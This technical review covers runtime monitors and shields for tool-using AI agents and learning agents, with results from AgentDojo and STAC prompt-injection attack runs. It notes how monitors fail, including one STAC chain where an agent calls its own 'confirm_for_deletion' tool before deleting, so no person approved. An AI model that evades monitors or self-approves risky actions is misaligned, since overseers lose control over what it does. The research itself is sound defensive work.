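A monitor can enforce "delete only after an approval" with one stored bit, provided that approvals appear in the log it reads. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues examined whether approvals appear in the public collections of agent runs that researchers use to study attacks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, they replayed recorded runs through MonPoly instead of running agents themselves. MonPoly is an existing monitor for rules in temporal logic, which can also refer to times and to data such as account numbers.

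### Five rules on recorded runs

Each of the five rules has the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The risky actions are

- deleting or cancelling something,
- switching off a protection,
- paying or transferring money,
- sending or sharing data,
- changing a device or a configuration.

On a trace $a_1 \dots a_n$, the monitor raises an alarm at step $i$ when

$$a_i \text{ is risky and there is no } j < i \text{ such that } a_j \text{ is an approval.}$$

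Any earlier approval in the run satisfies the rule, however old it is and whatever it was for.

A program sorted the calls into types by searching for words in the tools' names, such as "delete", "transfer" or "confirm". The first version also searched for "ack", to match "acknowledge". But "slack" contains "ack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks with an alarm from 61.6% to 70.1%.

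The recordings came mainly from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, some of them with hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. STAC contains only attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look ordinary until the last one, which is harmful.

| Recordings | Number | With an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 | 71.8% |
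| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 123 | 36 | 29.3% |

For STAC, the table counts alarms at the harmful last step. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 chains. This agreement is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. Because the five rules raised so many alarms on benign runs, Kekatos and colleagues consider them suitable for picking out runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

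### Why the alarms depended on the type of action

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and only six of the 483 STAC chains do. When a log contains no approval, "risky and not approved" means the same as "risky", so the five rules amount to one memoryless rule that bans whole types of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

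Such a ban works poorly when attacks and ordinary work use the same tools. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of the 24 benign runs. On the travel tasks, where agents seldom move money or send anything, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

A recorded approval can be weak evidence that a person approved an action. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the record. The monitor raises no alarm because the confirmation came before the deletion. But the agent made the confirmation call itself, and no person may have agreed to deleting the record.

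The design of these tests makes approvals rare. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can respond to a proposed action. STAC's users write 2.6 messages per run on average, but they give permission before the harmful step in only three chains.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from tau-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. Its agents have instructions to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data, and the customer writes about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer explicitly approves such a change beforehand. A rule that requires approval could therefore distinguish approved from unapproved changes in these runs, but Kekatos and colleagues could not measure how well it detects attacks because tau-bench doesn't label any runs as attacks.

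### A rule that uses the past

Suppose two banking agents each read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One pays a supplier who appears in the transaction history. The other pays an account whose number appears only in the text of an email. The final call to send money doesn't show where the account number came from, but the earlier steps do.

Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule on payments with one that raises an alarm when

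$$\text{transfer}(p) \ \land\ \neg\,\text{once}\ \text{known\_payee}(p),$$

where "once" means "at some earlier point in the run". A payee $p$ is known if earlier account data listed it as a sender or recipient.

| Rule on banking payments | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No payment without an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| No payment to a payee not seen in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |

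Using the payee's history removed five of the 11 false alarms but only about 12% of the correct ones. A genuine first payment to a new supplier would still cause an alarm. A similar rule for email flags recipients who haven't appeared in a contact or participant field. It reduced the alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9% on benign runs and from 42.5% to 39.2% on successful attacks.

These rates are uncertain because they come from only 25 benign banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models, and the payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none. They report this as highly significant, but the payee rule could not have added an alarm, because every payment it flags would also have triggered the broader rule. The size of the reduction is more informative: about 11 percentage points in the pooled runs, compared with 20 points in the original 25 runs.

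The gain is also smaller once the other rules are restored. Across all four kinds of AgentDojo task, with runs pooled over models, adding the payee and email conditions lowered the share of benign runs with any alarm from 29.0% to 24.2%. Many runs that no longer broke one rule still broke another.

### What a log has to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each entry in an agent's log contain twelve fields: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and a label for how far the source can be trusted. The program that runs the agent has all this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work.

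A rule can use an approval number to tie an approval to one payee and one amount, so that permission to pay \$40 does not also cover \$4,000. A rule can also make an approval expire if the log records times. AgentDojo and STAC do not record times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such rules. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. These tests show that MonPoly can handle time limits, but they do not measure how often real agents break them.

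Outsiders must also be unable to write to the recorded history, because a rule that relies on past entries is only as reliable as those entries.

Adding more fields to AgentDojo would not have made it possible to test rules about approvals, because its users never get the chance to give approval. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most useful new test would combine tau-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

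The main AgentDojo figures come from GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Across 22 models with recorded runs, the five rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs. Replaying recorded runs also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might find a permitted way to finish the task, give up, or keep proposing the same call. Researchers have to enforce the rules while the agent is working to find out.

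### Three systems that block actions during a run

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath and colleagues present *Agent-C*, a system whose rule language includes words such as "Before", "After" and "Forall". Under one of its rules, a retail agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer. Checking the second condition requires the shop's database as well as the trace.

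When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules, the trace so far and the call into a logical formula. A solver checks whether any continuation would satisfy the rules. If none would, the call would complete a bad prefix, and the language model has to generate a different call. With open models, Agent-C can discard just the rejected call and resume generation from that point, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt. An "After" rule, such as "close every file you open", has no bad prefix, so Agent-C checks it when the agent tries to finish and ends the run with an error if a file is still open.

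Tau-bench has no tool for recording a customer's confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues added one. The agent calls this tool itself, so a rule that requires the call guarantees that the agent recorded a confirmation before it acted, but not that the customer gave one.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe *ContrAgent*, which grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, the company where Xiao and Liu work. Designers write rules in a temporal logic for finite traces, and each rule behaves as an automaton of the kind described earlier. ContrAgent stores counts outside the automaton, so a limit of 1,000 refunds does not require 1,001 states. Each rule combines an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, if the service that supplies refund limits fails, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather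 than a violation by the agent.

When ContrAgent refuses an action, it explains what is missing, such as a check that must come before the refund. If a rule requires a particular next action, it refuses all others. If a rule only requires something to happen eventually, it reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

*Reason Less, Verify More*, by Reddy, Challaram and Basu, tests four checks, which it calls *gates*, on an airline agent. The gates are written in Python, without a special rule language. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, another whether a baggage change follows the airline's allowances, and a third whether the number of passengers stays the same. The fourth is the only one that needs the history of the run, because it requires the agent to have read a record in the current session before changing it.

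### Effects on task success

| System | Live test | Agent's model | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | tau-bench, retail | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C | tau-bench, retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C | tau-bench, airline | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| ContrAgent | SOPBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 90% |
| Gates | tau²-bench, airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
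| Gates | tau²-bench, airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

In these tests, enforcement either raised success or left it almost unchanged. The rows are hard to compare because "success" is defined differently for each system. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) separates three outcomes: success without a violation, success with one, and failure. Agent-C's figures count only the first, so some of the rise for Qwen3-32B may come from runs that would have finished the task without enforcement but broken a rule. ContrAgent's figures cover only tasks that the rules permit. The gates' figures depend on whether the database is correct at the end.

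The airline test shows how a refusal can help an agent succeed. The tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's rules forbid. If the agent cancels a booking that doesn't qualify, it gets no error message, and the database is then wrong. Of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o mini, 78% were silent in this way. A gate blocks the cancellation and returns the reason to the agent. The researchers did not test how much of the improvement comes from the block and how much from the explanation.

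In a repeat of the GPT-4o mini test with new random seeds and three times as many runs, success again rose by about 12 points. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the test was not repeated. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden calls, a set of gates brought no improvement.

SOPBench, the test used for ContrAgent, gives agents tasks in seven areas of customer service. The operating procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of making the agent follow the procedure.

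| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

An agent with the procedure in its prompt refused many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more conditions. ContrAgent adds nothing to the prompt, so the agent learns about a skipped step when ContrAgent refuses a call. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. However, the weaker agent completed fewer of the permitted tasks (68%).

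The 98% may not hold for other runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same rules caught 75.1% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that their rules don't cover. The rules wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

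Agent-C's main safety result also depends on which rules its designers wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks without Agent-C, and in 100% of both with it. On 17 retail tasks in which the user asked for something forbidden, the agent did it in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. But Agent-C is built to refuse every call that breaks an encoded rule, so a perfect score is no evidence that the encoded rules match the written ones. The solver and the repeated attempts also take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

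### How much of the benefit comes from memory

These results show that checking actions during a run can prevent violations without reducing task success much. They show less about the value of remembering earlier actions, because the methods that Kamath and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used for comparison differ from their own systems in more than memory. For example, the Agent-C tests include AgentSpec, another rule checker, which has a different rule language. AgentSpec did worse than Agent-C on retail tasks and slightly better on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where it completed 38.7% and Agent-C completed 35.8%.

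Reddy and colleagues measured the individual effects of the original four gates and a fifth candidate. They compared each refusal with the reference solution for the task.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Booking qualifies for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage change follows the allowances | 42 | 2 |
| Basic economy rules (fifth candidate) | 18 | 15 |
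| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate, which needs no memory of the run, was the only one whose removal lowered success. Removing the gate that checks for an earlier read raised success slightly. That result comes from one rule in one airline test, so it is weak evidence about memory in general, but it shows that a rule can depend on a run's history without helping the agent finish its tasks.

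The payee rule is still the clearest evidence that giving a rule memory helps, because both versions of the rule were tested on the same recorded runs. A live test would give the same agent the same tasks twice, once with a rule that refuses all unapproved payments and once with a rule that also checks the payee's history. This would show whether fewer false alarms lead to more completed tasks.

A correct refusal can leave an agent stuck. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, though it was free to. On one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept trying, but the same check kept blocking it. It never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts.

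## Prefixes from which harm can no longer be avoided

A checker that refuses only the action that would complete a violation can be too late, because earlier actions may have left the agent with no safe way to continue. Suppose a robot is four cells from its charger and has two units of battery left. At each step it moves one cell towards the charger, moves one cell away or waits, and each option uses one unit. The rule is that the battery must never run out away from the charger. The robot has not broken the rule, and a check that the battery is above zero passes. But whatever the robot does, its battery will run out in two steps, when it is still at least two cells from the charger.

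### Bad prefixes and doomed prefixes

Let $d$ be the distance to the charger and $b$ the battery level. If $b \ge d$, the robot can drive straight to the charger and stay there. If $b < d$, the battery will run out before the robot reaches the charger, whatever the robot does. The states with $b \ge d$ form the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever its environment does.

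Now suppose the charger has a door that the environment may shut for one step, at most once per trip. A robot that finds the door shut has to wait, which uses one unit. A robot away from the charger therefore needs $b \ge d + 1$ until the door has shut.

A robot with $d = 4$ and $b = 4$ still gets home if the door stays open, so its trace so far is not a bad prefix, which would have no permitted continuation. But the robot cannot make sure the door stays open. Its trace is therefore a *doomed prefix*, meaning that it contains no violation yet but the agent can no longer guarantee avoiding one.

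The office agent never reaches a doomed prefix, because it can always keep its rule by not sending anything. If nothing happens unless the agent acts, the same is true of any safety property, because stopping early never breaks one. Doomed prefixes arise when something other than the agent keeps changing, such as a battery, a clock or another person's behaviour.

### Solving a safety game

The winning region comes from solving a *safety game* between two players. The agent chooses its actions, and the environment chooses everything the agent does not control, which here is the door. The agent wins if the game never reaches a violating state. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard algorithm, which works backwards from the violations:

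1. Start with the set of violating states.
2. Add every state in which, for each action of the agent, the environment has some response that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

If $T(s, a, e)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent does $a$ and the environment does $e$, each round computes

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } T(s,a,e) \in D_k\}.$$

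The states that never enter the set are the winning region.

One example has a corridor of four cells and a battery that holds five units. The state must also record whether the door has already shut on this trip, just as a product automaton records a rule's history.

| Round | States added if the door may still shut | States added if it has already shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $b=0$, $d=1$ to $4$ | $b=0$, $d=1$ to $4$ |
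| 1 | $b=1$, $d=1$ to $4$ | $b=1$, $d=2$ to $4$ |
| 2 | $b=2$, $d=2$ to $4$ | $b=2$, $d=3$ and $4$ |
| 3 | $b=3$, $d=3$ and $4$ | $b=3$, $d=4$ |
| 4 | $b=4$, $d=4$ | none |
| 5 | none | none |

Round 0 contains the violations. In round 1, the algorithm adds the state in which the robot is one cell from the charger with one unit of battery left, because the environment can shut the door and the battery then runs out. If the door has already shut on this trip, the robot gets home, so the algorithm does not add that state. In round 2, it adds the state in which the robot is two cells away with two units left, because moving closer leads to the state added in round 1, and waiting or moving away is no better.

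Round 5 adds no states, so the algorithm stops. Away from the charger, the remaining states are those with $b \ge d+1$ if the door may still shut, or $b \ge d$ if it has already shut. From a state added in round $k$, the environment can force a violation within $k$ steps. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

### From the winning region to a shield

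A *shield* is a checker that blocks any action that could lead out of the winning region $W$:

$$\text{permit } a \text{ in state } s \iff T(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e.$$

For a robot two cells from the charger, with the door still able to shut, the shield gives these verdicts:

| Battery | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 3 | towards |
| 4 | towards, wait |
| 5 | towards, wait, away |

The shield permits at least one action in every state in $W$, because the algorithm would have added a state to the losing set if every action there could lead out of $W$. An agent that starts in $W$ and takes only permitted actions therefore stays in $W$ and never breaks the rule.

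No sound checker can permit an action that this shield blocks, because the environment can respond to that action by leading out of $W$, and from there it can force a violation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) states the same result in terms of strategies, deriving the least restrictive shield from the winning strategy that includes every other winning strategy.

A shield must be able to do more than refuse actions. With three units of charge at distance 2, the robot has to move towards the charger at once, and a refusal that left it standing still would make harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes two designs that avoid this problem. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions and require it to pick one, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

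Their running example is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres nothing would be wrong yet, but opening the valve could add six litres and bring the level to 100 before the valve could close again.

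### The first experiments with learning agents

Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for systems that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions earn reward by trying them and may do damage in the process. They compared agents with and without a shield on several tasks.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
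|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Never crash or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Only agents without a shield had negative rewards |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | Never hit a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Only agents without a shield had negative rewards |
| Car driving round a block | Never hit a wall | 2 s | No crashes with the shield, while the other agent still crashed late in training |
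| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and not too early without divers | – | No violations with the shield, and similar scores |
| Water tank | As above | under 1 s | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

In the 9×9 grid, an agent trained without a shield but with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, while the shielded agent did.

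An agent trained with a shield may not be safe without it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can either punish the agent for proposing that action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. An agent that receives the replacement's reward has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that even a punished agent's final policy would avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

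They say the method's main drawback is that it needs a model. The model can be coarse. In the driving task, the shield's only information was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The model also needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the environment might do. If the door stays shut for two steps and the model allows for only one, a robot that left home with one unit to spare may be stranded, even though the shield worked as designed. Similarly, Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

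When the environment is a simulation, a program can produce the model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single function call turns a small grid world into a model that a verification tool can read, and the user never has to write or inspect it. The tool computes the shield once, before training starts. This works only for environments that someone has described in code.

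### When no action is free of risk

If the door could stay shut for any number of steps, no battery would be large enough. The winning region would shrink to the charger, and the shield would keep the robot there, where it would be safe but could do nothing useful.

One remedy is to accept a small risk. Suppose the door is shut on each attempt with probability 0.1, independently of earlier attempts. A robot that heads straight for the charger arrives at the door with $b-d+1$ units, enough for that many attempts. It is stranded only if all of them fail, which has probability

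$$0.1^{\,b-d+1}.$$

That is 10% with nothing to spare, 1% with one spare unit and 0.1% with two.

Koenighofer and colleagues define a *probabilistic shield* that permits an action if, after it, the agent could still limit the risk of a violation within the next $h$ steps to at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a long enough horizon, the robot may do anything that leaves it at least one spare unit. They limit the horizon because even an unlikely failure may become certain over an unlimited time.

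Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold. Let $v(a)$ be the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after action $a$. Their shield permits $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a'), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1.$$

At $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it permits everything. At least one action always passes, so the agent cannot get stuck. But the comparison can block an action whose risk is very small. Waiting uses up a spare unit, which makes the robot's risk ten times as high. At $\delta = 0.5$ the shield would forbid waiting even if the risk rose only from one in a billion to one in a hundred million.

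Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They first learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. One full model of the game had about $10^{50}$ states, most of which differed only in which dots were left. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so they left them out, which reduced the model to about $10^{12}$ states. That was still too many to handle at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and split the work into many models of about a million states each. The computation for the largest maze took around six hours on one processor core.

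| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

These figures cover 300 training games per maze. The agents were simple, so the low win rates do not show how well a stronger learner would play. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Its success rate rose from 16% with no shield to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

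With three or four ghosts, the player often ended up surrounded, which Jansen and colleagues attribute to the ten-step horizon. The robot example shows why a short horizon fails. When the robot is 20 cells from the charger with 15 units of battery, it can no longer reach the charger, but its battery will last another 15 steps. A checker that looks ten steps ahead detects no problem until the robot has ten units left, and by then the robot is still at least 15 cells away. Looking $k$ steps ahead corresponds to stopping the backward algorithm after $k$ rounds.

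Koenighofer and colleagues tested the effect of caution on a simulated drone that delivers a package while wind sometimes pushes it off course. With $\varepsilon = 0$, which allows no risk, the drone flew all the way around a building, which lowered its reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ or $0.05$, it flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls than it did without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these two settings than with $\varepsilon = 0$ or no shield.

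Jansen and colleagues loosen their shield automatically when the agent stops making progress. This keeps the task possible, but it removes protection in the situations where the shield most obstructs the agent, some of which may be the most dangerous. Meeting their thresholds at each step also gives little assurance about a whole run, because each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and an agent that takes a permitted risk at every step violates that assumption.

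Even if a shield leaves the task possible, the agent may never complete it. For example, a shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but the drone may still never get there. Koenighofer and colleagues note that an agent will eventually do what is needed if it keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. If the agent can't be assumed to do this, the shield has to force the right action at some point, and it may do so when the agent was about to take that action anyway. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a winning region for requirements that include both goals to reach and states to avoid, and its shield permits exactly the moves that stay inside that region.

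### Learning to recognise dead ends

Without a model, an agent may still be able to learn from experience which states are hopeless. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies *dead ends*, states from which every course of action is certain to lead to a bad final outcome. The robot at distance 4 with two units is in a dead end. With four units and a door that may shut, it is doomed but not in a dead end, because the door may stay open. Fatemi and colleagues point out that an agent gets a signal when it reaches the bad outcome but not when it enters the dead end, which may be many steps earlier.

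Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for dead ends in hospital records. Their method gives a reward of −1 for a transition to a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Let $Q_D^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return after treatment $a$ in state $s$. Then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that any later treatment could achieve. A state is a dead end exactly when $Q_D^*(s,a) = -1$ for every $a$. They limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

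$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

If a treatment leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This limit is weaker than a shield, which would block the treatment.

They trained one neural network to estimate this value and another to estimate the chance of recovery, using records from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements in four-hour blocks and 25 combinations of fluids and drugs. On patients held back from training, the networks red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. They also classified 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Only 282 of the held-back patients died, so that 2.7% is at most about eight people.

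Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as proven dead ends. In a small grid world where the dead ends were known, a threshold of −0.7 separated them from most other states. For the patients, the researchers used −0.25 because the networks' estimates were imprecise. A flag therefore indicates high risk, and nobody can go back and try a different treatment to find out whether a flagged patient could have lived. The researchers also did not test the method at another hospital.

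A learned estimate can also misclassify a safe state as a dead end if it measures the risk of the agent's current policy instead of the best possible one. A robot that drives inefficiently might run out of battery from a state where a better policy would get it home. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) avoids this problem by using the best policy's risk. It assumes that failure follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end and discounts later failures by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The best policy's expected cost is then 0 in a safe state and at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ in a dead end, so a threshold between these values separates the two. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, the lower bound for a dead end is about 0.39. The agent still has to estimate these costs from experience, so errors are most likely in states it has rarely visited.

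### When the agent cannot see the whole state

All the shields so far are given the exact state. Suppose instead that the robot's battery gauge may be wrong by one unit in either direction. A reading of 5 could mean 4, 5 or 6 units, and the shield may permit only actions that are safe in all three cases. If the shield relies on a single reading, the robot needs a reading of at least $d+2$ while the door may still shut.

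In general, the shield has to track the set of states the agent might be in. A model with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ such sets, so even 20 states can give more than a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds shields on these sets and acknowledges that their number grows exponentially. Its method requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Koenighofer and colleagues note that an exact solution may be impossible to compute, but a shield that permits only some of the safe actions is still sound.

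### Doomed prefixes for agents that use tools

Agent-C's solver detects bad prefixes, because it checks only whether some continuation would satisfy the rules. A shield would check whether the agent can follow the rules whatever its tools return. ProbGuard is closer to a probabilistic shield.

This example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the server agent must end a contractor's access within three minutes of granting it. Each call takes one minute, and the revocation service may fail once. If the agent grants access and then runs two searches, one minute remains. A successful revocation would still meet the deadline, so a continuation exists and the answer to Agent-C's question is "yes". But if the service fails, the agent misses the deadline. The trace is doomed, and a shield would have refused the second search. The shield would also have to send the revocation itself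 if the agent did nothing.

This game is the same as the robot's at distance 1, with minutes in place of battery units. A full model of the server agent's environment would have to cover websites, colleagues and other programs, but this shield needs only nine states: one for "no access open" and eight for the combinations of minutes left and whether the service has already failed. The designer still has to justify the assumption that the service fails at most once. If the service could be down for three minutes, the only correct shield would never grant access.

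## Harms that add up over many steps

A shield that accepts a small risk at each step can allow a large risk over a whole run. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing some harm at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep the risk for the whole run below 1%, a designer can limit the risk at each step to 0.001%. This works even if the steps are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). But the limit may be far stricter than necessary. If all the harm comes from one faulty tool that spoils every step in 0.1% of runs, each step has a 0.1% risk, and so does the whole run, however long it is.

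A checker can read other quantities, such as money spent or messages sent, directly from the trace. How much it has to store depends on which quantity it tracks.

| Quantity | Example of a limit | What the checker stores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | no payment above \$500 | nothing |
| Sum | payments of at most \$10 in total | the total so far |
| Rate | at most five emails in any hour | the times of the last five emails |
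| Probability | at most a 1% risk of data loss per run | the sum of the estimated risks so far |

A trace shows whether a run lost data, but not how probable the loss was. For the last row, the checker therefore depends on someone's estimate of each action's risk.

### From a cap on each action to a remaining budget

Suppose an agent may spend at most \$10 on paid articles in a run of up to 100 actions. A memoryless rule that permits one purchase at some price also permits 100 of them. To guarantee the limit, the rule must refuse every purchase above $10/100 = 0.10$ dollars, so an agent cannot buy a \$3 article even if it needs nothing else.

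The remedy is to store the remaining budget $b$, which starts at 10. If $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, the checker applies

$$\text{permit } a_t \iff c(a_t) \le b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - c(a_t).$$

The agent can now buy the \$3 article and still has \$7 to spend.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this test on single steps is equivalent to the limit on the total if no cost is negative. Refunds are negative costs, and they make the test stricter than the limit because it requires the total to stay within \$10 at every moment. The checker would refuse the purchase of a \$12 article even if the agent later got \$5 back and so spent only \$7.

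The checker also needs a figure for each action's harm before the action is taken. If only a range is available, the checker can reserve enough of the total harm allowed to cover the top of the range, then release the unused part once the actual harm is known. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) adapts this method from databases.

An affordable action may commit the agent to later costs that break the limit. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, therefore compute the *minimal budget* $k^*$ that an action requires. In their model, each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and

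$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \left[\, d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \right],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the possible next states and $d$ is 1 if the step to $s'$ can cause damage. If taking out a subscription leads to three unavoidable charges of one unit each, its minimal budget is 3, and the checker refuses it when only two units remain.

The formula depends on which outcomes are possible, but not on how likely they are, so learning $k^*$ in a simulator takes fairly few trials. With 100 states, four actions and no possible outcome rarer than 1%, the paper's bound requires about 1,600 trials of each action in each state to find every outcome with 99% confidence.

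Wachi and colleagues' result also covers discounted costs, for which the update becomes $b_{t+1} = (b_t - c(a_t))/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 10, an agent can incur a cost of 0.1 at every step forever, because each step lowers $b_t$ from 10 to 9.9 and dividing by $\gamma$ brings it back to 10. The discounted total stays within the limit while the undiscounted total grows without bound.

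### Quantities that a finite trace can settle

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no requirements to functions that give each infinite trace a value. Such a function is *safe* if every false claim that a trace's value is at least $v$ can be refuted from some finite prefix of that trace. It is *co-safe* if the same holds for false claims that the value is at most $v$. It is *live* if, for every trace whose value is not the highest possible, at least one false "at least $v$" claim cannot be refuted from any finite prefix. It is *co-live* if the same holds with "lowest" in place of "highest" and "at most $v$" in place of "at least $v$".

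In their examples, the shortest response time is safe, since one quick response refutes the claim that all were slow. The longest is co-safe. The average is both live and co-live, because enough later responses can move it to any value.

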